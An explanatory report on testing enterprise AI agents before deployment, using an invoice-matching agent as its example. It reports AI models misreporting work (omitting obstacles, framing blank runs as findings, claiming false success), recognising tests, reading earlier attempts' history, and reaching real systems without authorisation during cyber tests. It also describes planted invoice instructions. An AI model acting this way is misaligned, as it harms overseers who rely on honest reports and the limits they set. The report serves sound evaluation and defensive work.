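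The formula is an argument, not a measurement of any real benchmark, but it explains why old public benchmarks are poor for choosing between good models. Most of their tasks are now too easy, and the answers have had years to spread. Tests built from last year's invoices avoid the second problem if the invoices have never left the company.

### Questions and local habits

A new clerk who didn't know which budget should pay for pump seals would ask someone. Many benchmarks give the agent complete instructions and nobody to ask. The Remote Labor Index, a freelance-work benchmark run by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, left out projects that required direct interaction with the client, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. TheAgentCompany is an exception. It simulates a small software firm, and its agents can message simulated colleagues.

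A benchmark that doesn't let agents ask questions can score them too high or too low. An agent that guesses confidently may score well but cause trouble in a company, where acting on a guess can move money. The same benchmark may fail an agent that would have asked a sensible question, because nobody is there to answer it.

Local habits are harder to include in a test because employees often follow them without writing them down. The research group Epoch AI had this problem when it tested whether AI could do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's charts and asking for a new one in the same style. The model produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required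 judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

Another task was to run a small pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague would probably have asked why so many answers were blank. The invoice agent could make a similar mistake by reporting that goods had never arrived when the connection to the warehouse system had failed.

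### When a model recognises a test

Tests often contain clues that they are tests. A simulated accounting system might have suppliers with invented names, no emails older than a week and an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule. If a model detects such clues and behaves more carefully than it would at work, its score will overstate how well it behaves there. This matters most for tests of conduct, such as those that check whether an agent stays within its permissions, because a model can usually identify the right behaviour.

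In its November 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI reported that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

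A grader that checks only the ledger could miss an omission like this, just as it can miss a skipped warehouse check. The omission could also mislead a person. If the invoice agent cannot open the warehouse record but writes "matched to order", the clerk reading the note will believe that the agent checked the record.

In the system card, the safety report published with the models, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. The blogger Zvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues for assuming that future versions will recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and a count of visible signs does not show how much its behaviour changed.

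Good results are harder to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but according to Zvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without showing it. Its zero is therefore weaker evidence about live work than it appears. A company can reduce the problem by building its tests from real records and checking whether the agent behaves the same way once it is live.

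### Current scores on paid and office work

To reduce this difference, some newer benchmarks use work that somebody has paid for. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

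The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark was released. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 percent. That figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators finished. Both figures predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so current agents may do better.

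The evaluators gave the agents generous conditions. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its work until it was good enough or the spending limit was reached. For Fable 5, that limit was $150 per project, not far below the median price of hiring a freelancer. Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones, so a company can't assume that an agent will manage a job just because a person could do it quickly.

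The low automation rate does not predict how agents will perform in a finance team, because matching invoices has little in common with animating an advertisement. AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, is closer to the finance team's work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores of 53.9 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That standard is stricter than most benchmarks use, and closer to what a company needs from repetitive work. Researchers at Princeton have proposed a wider set of reliability measures.

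OpenAI has replaced GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, with GDPval v2, an internal benchmark with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. On GDPval v2, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that had triggered a fallback model. The 5.5-point lead is a weak reason to prefer one supplier, because the scores cover different sets of tasks and the measure gives partial credit.

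The choice of tasks matters as much as the grading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. This suits tracking the best models, but is less useful to a company that wants a cheap agent for routine payments. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split in the previous model, which had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming.

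Epoch AI's test of its own jobs is the closest of these to what a deployer would do. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models could do 65 percent of the work, since the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised the results on every task if an employee had submitted them. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard.

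| Benchmark | Work | What the score counts | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Projects done at least as well as by a professional, judged by people | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 11 tasks from a research group | Requirements met, by the standards for employees | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Benchmark score | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9% |
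| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions on spreadsheets and reports | Questions answered correctly on all five attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62.5% |

These percentages are not comparable, because an agent could meet 65 percent of the requirements on every project and still have an automation rate of zero.

### The case that benchmarks understate agents

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI recommended a newer coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited its 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A researcher made the final decision after agents investigated, and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

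Some of the faulty tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected code that worked. Other tasks had misleading instructions or left out a requirement that the tests enforced. Only tests that checked too little would have helped the agents, and this was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of all tasks. The remaining broken tasks, about 25 percent of the benchmark, mostly had faults that can make a correct solution fail.

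Leading models' scores on these tasks nevertheless rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The models could not have scored much above 75 percent if they had failed every task whose flaws put them at a disadvantage, so they must have passed some of those tasks by guessing the hidden requirements or, possibly, by remembering the original fix. A score can therefore be too low for one reason and too high for another, and the two errors may not cancel out.

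Scores have risen quickly on other hard tests too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixfold since the index launched. A company that rejected agents because of last year's scores should test again.

Real work shows signs of the same progress. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project merged between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Unlike the code in METR's study, these changes had been through a real project's process, and people could revise them along the way. But three AI models estimated the hours, and the sample leaves out changes the project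 rejected. The study is better evidence about people working with agents than about agents working alone.

Epoch AI has also partly automated one of its own tasks, making basic charts. It removed the task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing it lowered the models' average score, so the 65 percent slightly understates how much of Epoch's original list they can handle. Companies hand over work one task at a time, so the chart result is more informative to a deployer than the average.

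### Predicting performance from capability profiles

If an overall score does not transfer to a new job, a company might instead measure the abilities the job requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They compare it to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing she cleared 85 percent of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

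The researchers listed 18 abilities, including working memory, planning and understanding other people, and wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability a question requires. Two AI models then rated about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings for them did not agree. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups, because questions that required one ability in a group tended to require the others.

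The next step was to estimate how much of each ability an AI system has. For every question and ability, the method calculates a margin:

margin = capability − demand

Both are on a logarithmic scale. Larger margins make a correct answer more likely, and the formula that combines them gives extra weight to the smallest, since one missing ability can be enough to cause a failure. The researchers ran this calculation in reverse to infer the capability levels that would best explain which questions a system got right and wrong, with a range of uncertainty for each level.

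To find out what jobs require, they surveyed employees and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, picked five abilities for each activity and divided 100 points among them. The suitability S of a system for an activity is then a weighted average:

log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where each c is the system's level on one ability and each w is that ability's share of the points. For example, the six systems in the study averaged 5.59 on factual knowledge and 1.99 on planning actions. An activity that depended 60 percent on knowledge and 40 percent on planning would get 4.15. With the weights reversed it would get 3.43.

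The evidence so far mostly concerns whether the calculation works. The researchers simulated 20 agents with known abilities, and the method recovered the shape of their profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But they used the same formula to create the simulated answers and to analyse them, so this does not show that real systems follow it. In the survey, people recruited through companies and people recruited online gave fairly similar weights to the abilities behind each activity.

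When the researchers applied the method to six real systems, it made less difference than its design suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little between activities. Employees had linked most activities to a similar core of abilities (knowledge, language, planning and memory), so a system that was better at these ranked higher for almost every activity. A single overall score would have led to nearly the same choice. The systems were older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers tested them without the tools and memory that a scaffold provides.

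The two abilities the researchers dropped were prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, and attention with inhibitory control, which includes resisting an obvious but wrong response. The invoice agent needs both when a supplier promises a credit note and the payment has to wait until the note arrives. The weighted average can also hide a weakness, because strong language skills raise the score even if the agent cannot plan.

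Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demands. The result therefore compares systems but gives no probability of success, and nobody has yet checked it against how agents performed after deployment. The researchers recommend it for choosing which tasks to pilot. The finance team cannot use it to predict how many of its 10,000 invoices an agent will get wrong, or to decide how many a clerk should review. A method called READY addresses that question with results from the company's own cases.

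## How agents are specified and tested before deployment

Before a company can test an agent, it has to write down the agent's job and its limits, which are called its operational envelope. This is necessary because testers need a rule to judge the agent against. If the agent pays invoices, for example, they can only mark a payment wrong if it broke a rule. The company then tests whether the agent stays within its limits, first in copies of the company's systems and then on real invoices.

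### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an agent's envelope as a set of five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π stands for permissions, the actions the agent may take. Σ is its domain, the subjects it may deal with. Φ is a list of safety properties that must hold in every run, Γ contains the laws and company rules that limit its decisions, and Λ is its level of autonomy. The finance team might write this envelope for its invoice agent:

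| Part | The invoice agent's limits |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Read invoices, search orders and warehouse records, post matched invoices, schedule payments, refer cases to a clerk. It may not add suppliers or change their bank accounts |
| Domain | Invoices from existing suppliers for goods with a purchase order. No payroll, tax or contract disputes |
| Safety properties | Never pay an invoice twice. Never schedule a payment before checking that the goods arrived |
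| Governance rules | Accept price differences of up to 2 percent. Get a finance manager's approval for payments above $50,000 |
| Autonomy level | L2: act within these limits and refer other cases |

A run complies only if every step complies, so an agent that skips the warehouse check has violated the envelope even if the payment was correct.

Tuan and Sanyal distinguish four levels of autonomy. At L0 the agent suggests actions and a person approves each one. At L1 it proposes a plan, which a person approves. At L2 it acts within its limits but refers a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. An agent can be confident about an invoice it has misread, so a finance team should also list cases that always go to a clerk, such as price differences above 2 percent.

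### Deciding how much the agent may do alone

An agent can start with little freedom and gain more as it passes tests. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating company agents, proposes five levels of readiness:

| Readiness level | What the agent may do | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Experimental | Work in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with no sensitive data | Processes invented invoices |
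| 1: Assisted | Find and summarise approved information | Shows a clerk the matching order |
| 2: Supervised | Prepare actions that a person must approve | Drafts a payment for a clerk to release |
| 3: Controlled | Carry out limited actions within enforced rules | Pays matched invoices within its envelope |
| 4: Assured | Carry out approved workflows, with continuous monitoring, replayable records and periodic review | Does the same, with evidence an auditor can replay |

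The step from level 3 to level 4 mostly adds evidence and monitoring. Sure recommends that most companies begin at levels 1 and 2 and carry out a formal evaluation before high-risk deployments at levels 3 and 4. CAGE-1 also rates each of 12 areas, such as tool safety, on a scale from 0 to 4, so a vendor that advertises "level 3" should explain which scale it means. The framework is one author's proposal, illustrated with invented cases, and there is no evidence yet that companies using it have fewer incidents.

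A company's own records can help it choose. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. They grouped the moments at which staff chose a next step by the current activity, the type of item, how the company verified the invoice, the amount of money, and whether a person or a system was acting. This gave 668 situations. Their rule sends a situation to a person if any of three things is true:

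N < 50, or H > h, or w > 0.6

N is the number of times the situation occurs in the log, and w is a risk score between 0 and 1 that rises with the money involved. H is the entropy of the next step, which measures how much staff varied in what they did. H is 1 if they split evenly between two actions and 2 if they split evenly among four. The company sets the limit h.

With h at 2, an agent could handle 72.2 percent of steps alone, but only 49.6 percent of purchases from start to finish. With h at 1.5, the figures were 53.3 and 7.1 percent. A single step that needs a person interrupts the purchase, so an agent that automates most steps, as a vendor may claim, may complete few cases by itself. The least predictable activity was a change to an order's approval. Its entropy was 3.19, which is about as varied as a choice among nine equally common actions, so the finance team would have good reason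 to leave such changes to people.

Pal and Bhattacharya also built a simple program from the first 80 percent of purchases and tested it on the rest. The program always took the most common past action. With h at 2, it matched what staff had done on 63.7 percent of the steps it took alone, and it completed 16.1 percent of purchases with no referral and no mismatch. A modern agent should do better, because the program could not read an invoice. An action that differed from the staff's choice was also not necessarily wrong. The method is therefore more useful for finding situations with too few or too inconsistent examples than for predicting an agent's accuracy.

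### Five stages of testing

A cautious company tests the agent in five stages and moves it closer to real money each time.

| Stage | Who runs it | Comparison | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tools | The vendor's engineers | Each tool's result against a known record | Engineers fix the tool and repeat the check |
| Full tasks in a copy of the company's systems | The finance team, with an engineer | The agent's ledger entries and referrals against the correct outcomes | The team finds the cause, corrects it and reruns the whole set |
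| Hostile inputs | Security staff or outside testers | Every action the agent attempts against its envelope | The company removes a tool or narrows a permission |
| Shadow mode | The finance team | The agent's proposals against clerks' decisions on the same live invoices | The case joins the test set and the agent goes back to the copy |
| Limited pilot | The finance manager | Real payments against a pass mark set in advance | The manager stops the pilot, corrects the payments and returns the agent to shadow mode |

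Testing a single tool is similar to ordinary software testing. An engineer runs the order search for a supplier's open orders and checks the results against the accounting system. The engineer also checks how the agent uses the tool because, as IBM points out, an agent may be right to search a database but write the wrong query.

For full tasks, the team needs a copy of the accounting system that returns to the same state before each run. Otherwise, an invoice the agent paid in one run would look like a duplicate in the next. Data left over from earlier runs can also help an agent cheat. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking at the history of earlier attempts. A simulated system can also produce events that are hard to arrange in the real one, such as a warehouse database that returns nothing.

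Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, each with a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The test set also needs a balance of cases. If every test invoice contained a discrepancy, an agent that referred them all to a clerk would get a perfect score.

The company should run these tests on the complete agent, including the scaffold it will use at work. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code but 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so a score for the model alone would have been a poor guide to how either product performed.

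Hostile tests check what the agent does when somebody tries to misuse it. A tester might hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to use a new bank account, or pose as the finance director and ask it to skip an approval. Tuan and Sanyal also include requests for data the agent should not release and attempts to push it outside its role. If the agent changes the bank account, removing its tool for doing so blocks that route, provided that software outside the agent enforces the limit. Adding "ignore such instructions" to the agent's prompt is a poor fix because the model may still not follow it.

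In shadow mode, the agent processes live invoices while clerks continue to do the work, and nobody uses the agent's output. When the agent and a clerk disagree, a third person has to decide which was right, since the clerk may have made the mistake. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. A simulated test then showed that the cause was a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank, rather than the vendor, would have been liable for a missed match.

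In shadow mode, the agent's decisions have no consequences, so some problems don't appear. Suppliers never reply to its questions, and a wrong ledger entry never affects how a later invoice is processed. The finance team can find these problems in a pilot with real but limited payments, perhaps to 20 familiar suppliers, with a clerk releasing each payment. A statistical qualification test can then help decide whether the clerk may check fewer payments.

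### Keeping test agents away from real systems

Testing an agent on a copy of the accounting system is safe only if the agent cannot reach the real system from the copy. Several AI developers learned this in 2026 while testing their models' hacking abilities.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misconfiguration in test environments built by an outside company. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

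Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the first three in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity either. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

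Anthropic at first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. So telling an agent it is in a simulation does not make a test safe.

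Models can also escape an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, as they did in OpenAI's incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's recommendations include checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs while it runs, stating which systems the agent may touch, and holding outside test companies to the same standard.

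The invoice agent is much less dangerous, since nobody has asked it to break into anything, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a badly isolated test copy could still send real money by mistake. The copy should have no working bank credentials and no way to email suppliers. Before each round of tests, an engineer should try to reach the bank and the internet from the test machine and confirm that both attempts fail.

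### Generating test cases from rules

Past invoices make good tests, but they contain few rare events. Tuan and Sanyal propose generating the missing cases from an ontology, a structured description of a company's roles, business terms, measures and rules. For each rule, a model writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the rule contains a number, the model adds cases just above and below it. For example, if a pump seal was ordered at $50 with a 2 percent tolerance, the agent should pay an invoice for $51.00 and refer one for $51.01. The method also produces calculations for each business measure and hostile tests for each action the agent may take.

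To test whether the ontology helped, the researchers compared four ways of generating test sets for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. They generated 60 sets of 30 cases and measured how many of 125 legal requirements (25 for each combination of industry and country) the cases covered. They also put 25 deliberate faults, such as a wrong threshold, into agents' instructions and checked whether the tests exposed them.

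| What the model received | Requirements covered | Faults detected in test runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five imagined users combined with six types of situation | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology as ordinary text | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

Test cases generated from the ontology covered significantly more requirements than those based on imagined users, and this result held when two other models generated the cases. The ontology's smaller leads over the other two methods could be due to chance. The differences in fault detection were also not significant, and they don't suggest that the ontology finds more faults. A finance team without an ontology can therefore reasonably start by having a model generate test cases from the text of its payment policy.

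Even the best method left more than half of the 25 requirements untested, although 30 cases would have been enough to test each of them once. The team should mark which case tests each of its rules and write the missing cases by hand. It should also keep a complete list of these rules, because a rule missing from the list will get no tests.

The study has other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the results, including those for cases it had written. One of the researchers founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and the same author designed both the ontology and the list of requirements. The paper also proposes a certificate for agents that pass 95 percent of their tests, but no agent in the pilot did.

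### Graders and their errors

The simplest way for a grader to decide whether an agent passed a run is to inspect the final state of the records. Thinkingbox, a simulated set of business systems described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), compares the database after a run with the expected one, field by field. The agent may take any route to the expected state. For the finance team, this check would quickly find a wrong amount, a duplicate payment or a charge to the wrong department.

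A final-state grader can reject good work if its expected answer is too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. On another benchmark, its score rose from 42 to 95 percent after researchers corrected the tests and used a less restrictive scaffold. One fault was a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991.

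A grader can also make the opposite error and pass an agent that did nothing. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader replays the correct solution in the agent's database and does not restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own software reads the agent's result before it is overwritten, but the researchers' software read the database later and found the correct solution. An agent that only said goodbye and changed nothing therefore passed the database check. The finance team can test its own grader with an agent that does nothing and one that pays every invoice. The first should fail even on invoices that must not be paid, because it did not refer them to a clerk.

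An agent can also reach the correct final state while breaking the required procedure, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for rule violations in runs with perfect scores on a customer-service benchmark. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic itself when it was required to use a calculator. A much more common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which a Claude model did in 128 of 140 runs. This violation is often harmless, so a count of violations can make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

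Anthropic advises against tests that require an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes the designers did not expect. The finance team can avoid this problem by checking only the steps in its envelope. The agent has to check the warehouse before it schedules a payment, but it may search for the order by supplier or date.

Some results do not appear in a database, such as whether the agent's note to a clerk explains the discrepancy. For these, testers use a rubric, a list of statements that a grader marks true or false, such as "The note gives both the order price and the invoice price." Thinkingbox adds a rubric to 30 of its cases, for instance to check that the agent did not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. A vague statement such as "The note is helpful" produces inconsistent marks, and even a precise rubric misses any fault that its author did not think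 of. Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict.

A second model can apply the rubric to thousands of runs, but it may accept an agent's false report of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five models could tell these false successes from real ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service benchmark, even with the full task description. The judges also tended to give lower marks to agents that admitted failure than to agents that falsely claimed success, so a company that relied on such marks might choose an agent that misreports its failures. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models, and newer ones may do better.

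Judges also make mistakes at different rates with different agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared judges with human experts on 1,106 runs by four web agents. One judge, based on GPT-4o, passed between 4.7 and 17.9 percent of failed runs, depending on the agent. Suppose two invoice agents each fail 40 of 400 test cases, and the judge passes all their correct work. At those rates, it would report 38 failures for one agent and 33 for the other, and the finance team might pick the second even though both fail equally often.

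*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rate on one agent will hold for another. It recommends that people check a random sample of each agent's runs, though its authors have not yet tried the full procedure on real evaluations.

The evidence is more encouraging for judges with detailed instructions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a judge notes listing what the agent had to achieve in each task and took the majority verdict of several runs. The judge's agreement with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raised the result. A high percentage of agreement can also hide missed errors. If 95 of 100 runs are good, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 95 percent of the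 time, but its kappa is 0.

Human experts make mistakes too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, two experts both marked 84 runs and agreed on 89.3 percent of them. Experts are also slow and expensive, so Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using models where a test needs more flexibility, and having people check the models. For the invoice agent, code can check the ledger, a model can grade the notes, and a clerk can read a random sample that includes runs both graders passed.

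### Testing whether the agent waits for approval

Payments that need approval are a good test of these graders, because an agent can break the rule without changing the ledger. Sure describes an agent that an employee asks to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but company policy requires further approval above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, and its memory shows that the company has paid this supplier before. It should recognise that an earlier payment does not replace approval, and hold this one.

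The Enterprise Autonomy Benchmark tests such situations with three cases: a person approves the action, a person denies it, or the handoff to a person fails. It runs each case three times. An agent fails if it tries to act before approval, even when another system blocks the attempt.

In the finance team's version, the agent would prepare the $75,000 payment and ask a manager to approve it. If the manager approves, the agent should send the full amount once. If the manager refuses, it should cancel the payment and record the refusal. It should not retry with two payments of $37,500, each below the limit. In the failed handoff, the approval system is down and the request never reaches the manager. The agent should leave the payment unsent and report the problem. It should not treat silence as consent or tell the supplier that approval is on its way.

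To grade these test runs, the team needs a log of every action the agent attempted. If the agent tries to pay before approval and the bank's software stops it, the ledger looks the same as if the agent had waited. A blocked attempt should still count as a failure, because the next change to the bank's software might remove the block. The team should also test the block separately by sending an unapproved payment without using the agent.

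Nine runs are enough to expose an agent that usually ignores approvals, but they can easily miss an occasional lapse. An agent that acts before approval in 10 percent of runs has a 39 percent chance of passing all nine.

### How companies test agents in practice

Few companies appear to do all of this. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared two versions of the agent. The other five had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In regulated fields, some teams spent months collecting and labelling examples for their test sets.

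In the same study's survey, 74 percent of respondents with deployed agents had people check the results, 52 percent used a model as judge and 42 percent used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so the figures are rough. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used human reviewers. Some had experts review the cases the model judged with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

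Many teams also made testing easier by limiting what the agent could do. One agent for diagnosing software failures could write reports for engineers but not change the live system. Other teams checked an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them, or first gave the agent to their own employees, who could correct its mistakes.

The data are from April to November 2025, but a newer survey suggests that testing is still informal. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that build AI products. About 70 percent relied on developers to test as a side task, 26 percent had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and 63 percent had low confidence that a model update improved it. Both studies mainly describe organisations that build agents. A company that buys one may have less expertise, so it should ask the vendor for test results and also run its own tests.

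In *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 39 percent of the teams with deployed agents compared them with the software or people that did the work before. The finance team can easily make this comparison by giving its clerks some of the same test invoices. If the clerks get 1 percent wrong, an agent that gets 2 percent wrong would double the number of mistakes, from 100 to 200 a month.

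## Measuring reliability over repeated runs and changed conditions

An agent that processes a test invoice correctly may get the same invoice wrong the next day. An average success rate does not show how often this happens, or whether the agent fails mostly on certain kinds of invoice. To find out, testers run each task several times, vary the conditions and compare the results task by task.

### Two agents that score 90 percent

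Suppose two agents each get 90 percent of test invoices right. Agent A has a 90 percent chance of success on every invoice. Agent B always fails on the 10 percent of invoices that cover several orders and always succeeds on the rest. Either agent would make about 1,000 mistakes a month in the finance office.

Agent A could make a mistake on any invoice, so a clerk would have to check all 10,000 to find the errors. A supplier that sends one invoice a month would have a 72 percent chance of at least one mistake in a year. If the team reran a disputed invoice to find the cause, the agent would probably get it right. However, the team could run every invoice twice and compare the results. If the runs were independent, the second would give a different result for about nine in ten of the invoices A got wrong in the first.

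Running agent B twice would not help, because it would repeat its mistakes. The same suppliers would have trouble every month until someone noticed the pattern. The team could then give all invoices that cover several orders to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent.

The measure pass^k separates these agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks:

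pass^k = mean of pᵏ

Here p is the agent's success rate on one task. Over eight attempts, agent A scores 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, and agent B scores 90 percent. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Agent A scores higher on this measure, but it is useful only if somebody can recognise a successful attempt and discard the others before any money is transferred.

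Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts end the same way:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

It is 1 if, on each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time on every task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
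| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that testers must calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 90 percent to the eighth power would give 43 percent for both agents. Testers also have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, 0.9⁸ would tend to be too high because the calculation can count the same successful run more than once. The unbiased estimate is 35 percent, the share of all possible groups of eight different runs in which every run succeeded.

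### Repeated runs of business and programming tasks

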